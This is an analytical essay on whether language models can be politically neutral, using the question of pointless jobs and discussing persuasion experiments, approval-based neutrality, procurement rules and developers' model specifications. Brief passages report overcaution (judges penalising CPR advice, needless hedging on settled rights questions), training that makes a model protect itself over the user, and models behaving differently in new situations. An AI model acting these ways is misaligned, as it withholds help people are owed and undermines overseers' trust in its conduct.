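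A model's hidden slant can influence even people with opposing politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and asked them to divide a city's spare funds. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

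An explicit warning about a model's bias seems to help people resist its influence more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 people out of their economic misconceptions. Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale, though some of that fall might have happened without the conversation. Among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, agreement fell 28% less, and they argued back more. A model that people regard as partisan may therefore lose influence even when it is right.

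Most of these experiments used models instructed to persuade, and many participants knew this. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects found in a similar study of voters, also covered in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, might not carry over to real politics. None of the experiments concerned pointless jobs, and an ordinary answer about such jobs would probably change people's views less. But OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users, according to Timoneda, so even a small effect could change many minds.

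Developers can answer that dissatisfied users are free to choose another assistant, which gives users some protection if they know what they are choosing between. But a user sees only her own conversations, so she can't tell when the same assistant answers other people differently. The policy can also change without notice. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion but Grok 4.3 did not. Switching assistants may also make little difference, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences overall in how the six models changed people's views.

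If a company followed its own judgement about jobs, the answer would depend on the company. Many would probably prefer a reply that both sides have a point, since it is unlikely to lose them customers. A developer that sells software to automate office work also has a commercial interest in the subject, because employers who believe that much of their office work is pointless may be more willing to automate it. This gives other people a reason to examine the developer's choice, even if only the developer can make it.

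### The model's own assessment

A model is trained on more economics, sociology and anthropology than one person could read. It has no salary or department to protect, and it can compare evidence that specialists rarely bring together. If a default should reflect all the relevant evidence, the model's own assessment might be a better basis for it than any single group's.

A model told to think for itself may only reproduce the preferences of its training text and its raters. A developer could then present views it trained into the model as the model's independent conclusions. Models also tend to express more confidence than experts. Gürdal and Torul report an average confidence rating of 7.5 out of 10 for their 15 models, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

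Human experts also acquire their judgement through training, and a doctor's diagnosis isn't unreliable just because she learned medicine from other doctors. Training should be judged by whether it makes people more accurate. Researchers can test this for a model by asking it to predict the results of studies it had no access to, or the outcomes of policies before they are known. Under Christensen's requirement, the argument behind a model's answer about jobs can't count as evidence that the model is reliable on that subject, so the evidence has to come from its record on questions that someone else has checked.

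A model could defend a fairly definite assessment of the factual parts of the dispute about jobs. Some people do work that they think achieves nothing, but surveys don't support Graeber's larger claims about how common such work is or how fast it is growing. Users can check this assessment against the studies behind it instead of relying on the model's judgement.

A good record on facts would not give a model authority over values. Even if it could perfectly predict the effects of every telemarketer stopping work tomorrow, users who weighed lost sales against uninterrupted dinners differently would not have to defer to its view of whether the job was pointless.

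### Who can settle which part

All six candidates can contribute something, but their authority covers different parts of the question.

| Part of the question | Whose judgement has authority |
|---|---|
| Does a worker think the job is pointless? | The worker |
| Does anybody use what the worker produces? | The worker and the people who receive the work |
| Does competition eliminate idle staff? | Researchers who have tested it, from any discipline |
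| Is my own job worth my time? | The user who has the job |
| Which definition should official statistics use? | The public, after hearing the evidence |
| What should "pointless" mean for a user who hasn't said? | Nobody |

The table omits the model and the developer. A model can relay what the people with authority have found, and it may one day belong in the table with the researchers if its predictions prove accurate. The developer is responsible for choosing an answer, because the model will give one anyway, but owning the model doesn't make the developer an authority on offices or on what work is for.

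The last row is the hardest because none of the other candidates can settle it. Several definitions survive the experts' criticism, an assistant's users don't all have to share a definition, and this user hasn't chosen one yet. Whatever the developer picks will favour some people's values over others', so the developer has reason to look for an answer that people who prefer different definitions could all regard as fair.

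## What neutrality could mean and whether it can be had

People usually call an answer neutral if both sides of a dispute can regard it as fair. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. This leaves open what counts as favouring a view. A model might avoid favouring one by saying nothing, by giving each side the same number of words, or by writing something that both sides approve of, and each method produces a different response about pointless jobs.

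### Six ways to be neutral about jobs

Refusal means declining to discuss the question. It works well when a model knows too little to say anything useful, as when a manager describes two employees in a sentence each and asks which of them has the more pointless job. It works badly for "Do bullshit jobs exist?", because surveys have established much that a user might want to know. A model can also show bias by refusing selectively, as Fisher and colleagues point out. For example, it might explain the economist's case on request but decline to explain Graeber's.

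Neutrality could mean giving the midpoint between opposing views. This suits disputes about a quantity when both estimates are equally well founded. If one careful auditor thinks an office has 10 idle staff and another thinks it has 14, then 12 is a reasonable guess. But Graeber thought slightly more than half of all work was pointless, and an economist might say almost none is. The midpoint, about a quarter, doesn't follow from any definition of a pointless job, and either of them could move it by making a more extreme claim.

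Equal space means giving each side the same amount of text. This is a fair way to discuss whether a useful job should be defined by the worker's opinion of it or by the employer's willingness to pay for it, since both standards have serious defenders and no survey could decide between them. It works badly when one side has much better evidence. Repeated surveys don't support Graeber's claim that pointless jobs are increasing rapidly, so an answer with one paragraph for the claim and one against would mislead people. The result also depends on how the model counts sides, since economists get twice the space if it treats labour economics and public choice as separate traditions.

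Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence avoids that false balance. An answer about growth would be mostly about the surveys, with perhaps a sentence on the changing mix of occupations that Graeber relied on. This rule is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as evidence, as Graeber and his economist critics do. It also doesn't help with values, because evidence can't settle how much space to give a value judgment such as the worker's verdict.

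Overton pluralism means that one answer should present every view people regard as reasonable. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues first formalised the idea in 2024, according to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). An answer of this kind would improve on the cautious reply that offered only two definitions of a bullshit job. But a user who wanted two sentences would get an essay on five traditions, and somebody would have to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues call a closely related aim "reasonable pluralism", a phrase from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

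An answer has no perceived slant if readers don't think it favours either side. Asking readers can reveal loaded wording that a developer's own staff would miss, such as "make-work" for a job whose value is in dispute. Readers' opinions are a poor test on their own because an answer that tells the user nothing can pass, such as "Work means different things to different people."

### Maximum equal approval

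A seventh meaning also relies on readers, but it lets them reject empty answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed that the same percentage of people on each side should say a model's answer fairly includes their view, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. He called this maximum equal approval and compared it to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks whether the main participants in a dispute can agree that an article presents their views accurately.

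Stray rejected two simpler goals. One is to train a model never to change anyone's mind, but the model would then have to hide good arguments and relevant facts. The other is to require only that everything the model says is true, but a selection of true statements can mislead. For example, an answer that quoted only one of the surveys on useless jobs would mislead people.

The rule has two steps. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that an answer *y* gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, *P*. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

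y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Suppose that people who think many jobs are pointless and people who think few are pointless rate four answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Approval from people who think many jobs are pointless | Approval from people who think few are | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Graeber's case only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B: both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
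| C: a refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| D: the economist's case only | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Yes |

The refusal is perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer B to it, so the first step eliminates the refusal. B has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so the rule chooses it. A rule based only on the gap would have chosen the refusal.

The preference for equality can rule out an answer that one side likes much more and the other likes only slightly less. Suppose a fifth answer scores 0.90 and 0.63. The rule still chooses B, although switching would raise one side's approval by 0.24 and lower the other's by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues allow for other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, but a developer would have to justify that choice too.

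### What happened when people rated real answers

In May 2026, Stray and colleagues published a test of the rule using a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. Five models answered all 200 questions with minimal prompting. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph. That made 1,600 answers in total.

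The 7,434 participants, all from the United States, each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval among participants on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
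| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer scored only about 0.06 lower with each side than an answer that argued for that side's position. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on what makes a good answer about it.

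Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with liberals. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap by default but almost none when the researchers asked it for a balanced answer, so it can present both sides even though it leans by default. Grok's default answers had almost no gap on average, but they resemble the invented refusal in that, on 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other. Some of Grok's leans also cancel out in the average, since its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

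Including both sides lowered approval much more on some issues than on others. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on shifting police funding to social services. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph on these issues, as on the others, so Stray and colleagues attribute the drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". If enough people feel that way about a question, even the best available answer will have low approval.

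### Approval, slant and coverage

Other researchers have measured neutrality in ways that would rank the same answers differently. Stray and colleagues describe a study in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. A refusal can score as well as a good explanation on this measure.

Asking about parties would also be a poor way to detect slant on pointless jobs. The dispute doesn't divide people neatly into left and right, since orthodox Marxists and libertarians are on the same side. PARETO instead sorts people by their position on each issue. In its results, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, were only loosely related to whether people were liberal or conservative overall.

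Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage instead, in a study with 1,208 participants. Their OvertonScore is the share of views within the Overton window that an answer includes. Stray and colleagues point out that adding another view always improves this score but can reduce approval, because longer answers are harder to read and some people dislike seeing a rival view.

The two aims seem to conflict in practice. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality, so a model that covers more views may look less neutral. An answer about jobs that explained all five traditions would score well on coverage, but a reader who thinks managerial feudalism is nonsense might consider the answer biased for taking the theory seriously.

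### When both sides approve of a mistake

PARETO doesn't show how the rule would work for a claim that mixes fact and value. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. "Many jobs are pointless" involves both, and people can disapprove of an answer to it because they reject its standard or because they don't believe its facts.

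Choosing answers by approval can also favor an error that both sides believe. Suppose both sides in the dispute about jobs believe that office work has become much more pointless since the 1990s, though they disagree about why. An answer that repeats this belief might score 0.72 and 0.70 with the two sides, while one that reports the flat or slightly falling survey figures might score 0.61 and 0.60. Maximum equal approval would select the false answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison's findings on economic misconceptions showed that widespread error is a realistic problem.

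Stray and colleagues reply that most controversial questions involve values, and they suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect the rule to push models towards accuracy, because people will object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading ones for the other, but they describe this as a hypothesis for future research.

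The reply is convincing when the two sides disagree about a fact. If an answer exaggerated the number of pointless jobs, the economist's supporters would notice and mark it down. But neither side has reason to object to an error that both share or that neither can recognise. A developer could address this by first checking the candidate answers against the evidence, then applying the rule only to the accurate ones. People other than the raters would have to do the checking. For mixed claims, this would help with the factual part, to the extent that it can be separated from the evaluative part.

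The rule also requires someone to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that finds them in survey data. If a developer wants at most *k* sides from a population of *n* people, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least *n/k* people with similar views. With 1,000 people and four sides, a group needs 250 members for this guarantee. Because the method represents people rather than ideas, it could omit a theory few people have heard of, such as managerial feudalism, even if the theory explains some jobs well. A survey of anthropologists might restore it, but then the developer would be choosing whose opinions count.

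Equal treatment may also favour whoever already has more power. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, raises this concern after auditing Delphi, a model that learned ethics from large collections of people's moral judgements. Delphi's answers were closest to those of Democrats, further from those of Americans as a whole, and furthest from those of Republicans. Rystrøm argues that an appearance of neutrality can further marginalise people whom nobody consulted. For example, giving employers and cleaners equal space in an answer does not change employers' power to decide which jobs exist.

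Stray and colleagues offer three replies. Equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which often helps people with less power. Openly favouring one side would probably drive the other side to a different source of information. And people often disagree about which side is more powerful. These are good reasons for a model to treat the sides equally when it has no other basis for deciding, but they show only that favouring one side also has drawbacks.

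### The argument that neutrality is impossible

All seven meanings fail on some questions. Fisher and colleagues would expect this, because they argue that full political neutrality is impossible. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A neutral answer favours no political viewpoint over another.
2. The ideal of neutrality itself promotes values such as tolerance and civility, and so favours some viewpoints.
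3. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.
4. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
5. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it.
6. The text and the people that shape a model have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.
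7. Full neutrality is therefore impossible in theory, and current methods couldn't achieve it anyway.

The point about tolerance is correct but limited. An assistant that values civility favours civil people over uncivil ones, but it can still be neutral between economists and anthropologists, because both can argue politely. Fisher and colleagues accept that a restricted kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance and civility.

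The claim about moderate views is an objection to answering with the midpoint, but not to every answer. An answer that explains what follows from each of four definitions doesn't take a position halfway between them. Choosing those definitions still departs from neutrality, but less than asserting that a quarter of jobs are pointless.

A model's silence can help the stronger side, depending on the circumstances. If an employee asks whether her job is pointless and the model won't discuss it, her employer's view will probably prevail, because the employer decides whether the job continues. A student who can read both Graeber and The Economist's columnist loses much less from the model's silence. Neutrality is also hard to confirm, but an answer could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. Biases from training make neutrality harder to achieve in practice, though better methods might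 reduce them.

The argument therefore rules out an answer that depends on no values and is certain to favour nobody. Fisher and colleagues still think developers can approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole model, and one to all the models people use.

| Applies to | Approximation | Example for pointless jobs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
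| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss them | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | It says how many people work in administration | The fact may frustrate the user or seem to imply a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It explains the main traditions | Answers are long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | It says "yes" and adds that this follows Graeber | A label doesn't stop a biased answer from influencing people |
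| One model | Uniform neutrality | It gives a socialist and an investor the same answer | The answer ignores what each user needs |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | It gives each of them an answer that reflects their own views | It may reinforce what they already believe |
| One model | System transparency | The developer publishes tests of which tradition the model favours | The lean remains |
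| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants follow different traditions | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

These approximations can conflict. A model can't give everyone the same answer and also adapt to each user's views. Labels may not help much, since noticing the bias didn't protect people in the budget experiment with GPT-3.5. Stray thinks having a variety of assistants isn't enough, because it directs people to sources they already agree with, and because no designer can choose in advance the right moral position for every question in every country.

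A model can also present several views where it shouldn't. Fisher and colleagues asked older models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a subject on which the researchers thought a plain answer was appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a pluralistic answer to 68.8% of these questions. Before developers can decide how to be neutral about open questions, they have to decide which questions are open, and that choice can itself favour a side.

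### Whether an impossible goal is useful

A goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can fully achieve it. No court eliminates every prejudice, but some trials are fairer than others, and people can often say why. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". In the invented scores for the four answers about jobs, for example, no answer satisfies everyone, but B is better than a refusal for both sides.

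Whether one answer is more neutral than another depends on the measure. Cutting an answer from five traditions to two might raise its approval but lower its coverage, so there would be no single answer to whether it had become more neutral. A developer that calls its model neutral should therefore say which test it used and who the raters were. Otherwise the word may do harm by misleading users into thinking that nobody made a value judgement.

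If a user asks only "Do bullshit jobs exist?", it seems best for the model to report factual findings in proportion to the evidence, explain the main definitions of "pointless" fairly, and adjust the wording of that explanation until people who prefer different definitions approve of it about equally. This would still favour people who want an explanation over people who want a verdict.

### Neutrality in US government purchasing

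The United States government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models whose developers followed two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

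The second principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this openness requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The requirement is closer to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency than to equal treatment of opposing views.

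The order is not neutral by the other standards. It describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Calling an institution systemically racist is plausibly a mixed claim, because someone has to decide which unequal outcomes count. The order treats the use of that concept as ideological, which many people on the other side of the dispute would reject. FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan stirs confusion* (2025) quotes Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, as saying that the order held vendors to "an impossible standard".

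On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests that give a model paired political prompts and compare its answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires two years after it was issued unless OMB extends it.

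The memorandum specifies no test or minimum score for models, so it leaves open which of the seven meanings applies. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved away from the language of neutrality in its own contracts. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) says the draft clause of March 2026 would have stopped models from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This would have ruled out many refusals as a way of staying neutral. The final clause, issued on 28 September, replaces the principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract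 Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow.

Part of the older approach survives. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and it could mean very different things to different people.

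The executive order and OMB's memorandum still bind agencies. In October 2026 the Department of Defense issued standard contract language based on both principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The contract language gives contractors 15 business days to respond after the department notifies them of an answer that may break the rules.

None of these rules determines how a model should answer questions about pointless jobs. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts and analysis, but it doesn't specify which definition to use when the facts depend on one. The ban on encoding judgements applies only to what developers do intentionally, so it doesn't seem to cover a tendency to give the economist's answer if the model acquired it from training text without anyone noticing. A developer that deliberately trained the same tendency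 into a model could apparently comply by disclosing it.

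## What neutrality asks of a model trained to have values

Developers do build value judgements into their models on purpose. They call this alignment, which means training a model to behave according to values that its developer has chosen, such as honesty and concern for the people it affects. Such a model seems unable to be neutral about pointless jobs, because nobody can say whether they exist without first making a value judgement. Written out in full, the argument runs:

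1. Alignment gives a model values.
2. A model can't answer a mixed question without judging what its terms should mean.
3. A model with values will make that judgement according to its own values.
4. An answer based on the model's values favours people who share them.
5. An aligned model therefore can't be neutral on mixed questions.

It is doubtful that a model must use its values to judge the dispute just because it has them. Someone who cares about honesty won't misquote Graeber or the survey figures, but caring about honesty doesn't settle whether a job that benefits only the employer is useful. People in several professions have strong values and still keep some of them out of their work.

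### The judge, the civil servant and the editor

Many judges had firm opinions about politics and economics before they joined the bench, and some had campaigned for those opinions. A judge who thinks corporate litigation is a waste of talent can still rule fairly in a contract dispute between two companies. Her commitment to fairness affects how she runs the trial, but her opinion of litigation need not affect the result, because she can decide by the contract and the law. A model asked whether a job is pointless has no such law to apply, unless a user supplies a definition and asks the model to use it.

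Civil servants take their aims from a minister. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, recalls a flatmate who joined the Treasury after working for a Labour MP. When Rutter asked how she could champion benefit cuts, the flatmate said it was like football, where you have to cheer for your team. An assistant does something similar when it writes one speech for a politician who wants to sack administrators and another for the administrators' union.

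This separation is less complete than it sounds. ukcivilservant's *Could the Civil Service Restrain a Populist, Anti-Democratic Government?* points out that officials use discretion at almost every stage of policymaking, because ministers' instructions are rarely specific enough to guide them. An official whose minister wants to abolish "pointless posts" would have to decide which posts are pointless. A user who types only "Do bullshit jobs exist?" gives a model even less guidance.

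The closest comparison is an encyclopaedia editor, who has no statute or minister to follow and writes for readers who disagree. She may think Graeber's theory is nonsense and still describe it accurately, because accuracy is one of her values. But she has to choose between "Bullshit jobs" and "Perceived uselessness at work" as the article's title, and decide how much space to give each critic. On a public encyclopaedia, other editors can see those choices and reverse them. A user of an assistant sees one answer and can't tell what the model left out.

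All three need some values to be impartial at all, since an editor who didn't care about fairness would have no reason to state a rival's case well. Neutrality therefore requires a model to let values such as fairness restrain its other values. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude but was speaking for himself, drew a related distinction in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. A model's values can limit what it helps with or shape how it treats people, for instance by making it honest. They could also lead it to promote social goals, a role he called much more "dicey". A model can refuse to help build a bioweapon and be honest with everyone without having any view of telemarketing, but it would need one if it were trying to promote socially useful work.

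In practice these kinds of values may be hard to keep apart. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, warns that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Similarly, a model trained to care about people's wellbeing might come to trust unhappy workers' accounts of their jobs too readily, even if nobody had trained it on that subject. The argument against neutrality could therefore be right about a particular model, but a developer would have to test the model to find out.

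### Deciding which disputes are open

A critic can accept all this and reply that restraint also involves taking sides. The judge, the official and the editor each treat some questions as settled, and no serious encyclopaedia presents the case for slavery as one of two respectable views. A model that practises reticence discusses a question without stating its own verdict, but someone must first decide that the question is open. Calling "Do bullshit jobs exist?" open implies that neither the market economist's argument from competition nor Graeber's testimony from workers has settled it.

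The critic is right that this is a verdict, but people on opposite sides can share it. An economist who thinks few jobs are pointless can agree that informed people disagree about it. A developer can also check whether a model applies the same standard to similar questions. Suppose it treats the usefulness of oil lobbyists as an open question but says flatly that diversity officers do pointless work. Both questions depend on whose benefit counts, so unless the evidence about the two jobs is very different, the model is probably taking a political side.

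It also helps to judge whether individual claims are open, rather than whole topics. If a developer labelled the whole subject of pointless jobs "controversial", Graeber's claim that these jobs are increasing rapidly, which the surveys don't support, would look as open as the question of how to define them.

Some difficult cases would remain, because people disagree about how much agreement settles a question and whose agreement matters. Whoever sets that standard makes a value judgement, even if they apply it consistently.

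### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says honesty requires Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when official bodies take a different position. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. In a later passage on protecting people's ability to think for themselves, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and asks it to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do.

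The two passages can be reconciled, because Anthropic says that Claude can keep an opinion to itself without being dishonest. A model may decline to say which definition of "pointless" it prefers, but it must not describe the evidence on growth as inconclusive just to avoid annoying Graeber's admirers. If the passages did conflict, honesty would probably take priority. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, but it lets companies that build products on Claude turn off balanced answers, for example in a debate practice app that supplies one-sided arguments.

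OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among its rules. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that its models should not steer users "with an agenda" but should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* adds that the rules forbid steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, so under either company's rules a model shouldn't quote only the survey that suits one side.

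OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user who asks for Graeber's view should therefore get it, but a user who merely mentions being a socialist should get the same facts as everyone else. The rule is meant to prevent the kind of mimicry seen in the experiments on user biographies.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a model should have aims of its own. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue independently, because otherwise OpenAI would be judging morality "at a very broad level". Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and apply them with judgement. The argument that alignment rules out neutrality therefore seems to apply more directly to Claude. But OpenAI's rules also express values, such as intellectual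 freedom, and a model that follows them perfectly must still decide what "pointless" means when nobody has told it.

### Which rule covers pointless jobs

The existence of pointless jobs is disputed, but unlike abortion, it isn't a question that parties campaign on, and most people can discuss it without feeling that their deepest convictions are at stake. Anthropic's passage on even-handedness covers "political and social topics", which probably include the usefulness of work. Its advice against unsolicited opinions wouldn't stop a model from giving its view to a user who asks whether bullshit jobs exist, because that user has asked for it.

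In the same passage, Anthropic also asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus", which fits this case better. There is no moral consensus about what makes work worthwhile, so a model following this rule would explain more than one definition. It would not have to give equal weight to every factual claim Graeber or his critics have made.

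Anthropic also prefers neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. "Bullshit job" is loaded, but replacing it with "low-productivity employment" would change the question, as the case of the hand-weaver showed. A model can keep the user's phrase and explain what it might mean.

Sometimes the context makes clear which framework an answer assumes. Anthropic lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, as long as it is clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot. Similarly, a model can tell a student that Graeber classed telemarketers as goons without endorsing his theory. The question "Do bullshit jobs exist?" doesn't provide that context on its own, so a model that means "yes, in Graeber's sense" has to say "in Graeber's sense."

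OpenAI's rule works well for the factual parts of the question. An objective definition of "pointless" is harder to give. A model might take objectivity to mean leaving the definition open, or it might adopt an economist's measure because it sounds technical. An instruction to be objective can't settle trade-offs between values. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone doesn't settle them either, and that models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on.

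### Whether models follow their rules

*Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, concedes that Claude's answers "might not always adhere" to it. OpenAI says its own models fall short because training can lag behind changes to the rules, teach something that conflicts with them, or miss unusual situations. It adds that a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

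*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,360 prompts to test individual statements from these rules, and language models judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each developer's models answered prompts based on that developer's rules and judged the answers. Anthropic's models scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64.

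These scores don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers. They also don't show which company's models behave best, since each company had different rules. The results are also old. The newest models in the main comparison were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Anthropic rules were from 2023, well before the current constitution.

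The judges could also be too literal. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than on OpenAI's rules as a whole, but OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Using a model to judge political answers is especially risky because it may not detect a slant it shares. If GPT-4.1 treats the employer's willingness to pay as the plain meaning of "useful", it will probably pass an answer that does the same. Averaging the verdicts of judges from three companies changed the scores little, but this is only mildly reassuring because models from different companies often lean the same way.

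OpenAI released its own tests, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It believes the results show real and broad improvement over time, with a small part of the gain coming from judging older models by newer rules. The PARETO ratings published two months later were less favorable. Liberals liked the default answers of both companies' models better than conservatives did, although both companies ask for even-handedness. Approval is an imperfect test of compliance, though, because one side may dislike an answer that is accurate and fair.

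### The objection that alignment is an ideology

A critical theorist would say that a model could follow these rules perfectly and still favour one outlook. In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko (2025) studied documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published about post-training, including instructions to the workers who rate answers. He argues that companies that need to make a profit align their models with whatever helps sell them. On his account, "safety" largely means protecting the company. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist remarks, and later developers wanted to avoid similar scandals.

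Zajko grants that today's chatbots affirm equality, but he regards it as a particular liberal kind, which means treating people the same regardless of gender or race and leaves out more radical changes to society. Someone who shares his view could object similarly to a reply that lists definitions of pointless work and invites the user to choose. Such a reply makes the definition a matter of personal preference, when the critic wants to know why employers' definitions normally prevail.

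A commercial motive doesn't show that a rule is bad. It would be right to stop a chatbot from producing racist abuse even if the company cared only about sales. Zajko's evidence is also fairly old, since the documents date mainly from 2022 and 2023, and he says his own trials of chatbots fall short of an audit. His objection is strongest where fairness and commercial interest diverge. For example, an answer that tells the user nothing may still suit the developer because it is too bland for any customer to object to.

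Anthropic concedes part of the criticism by describing its approach to ethics as "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions. It hopes instead to make value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

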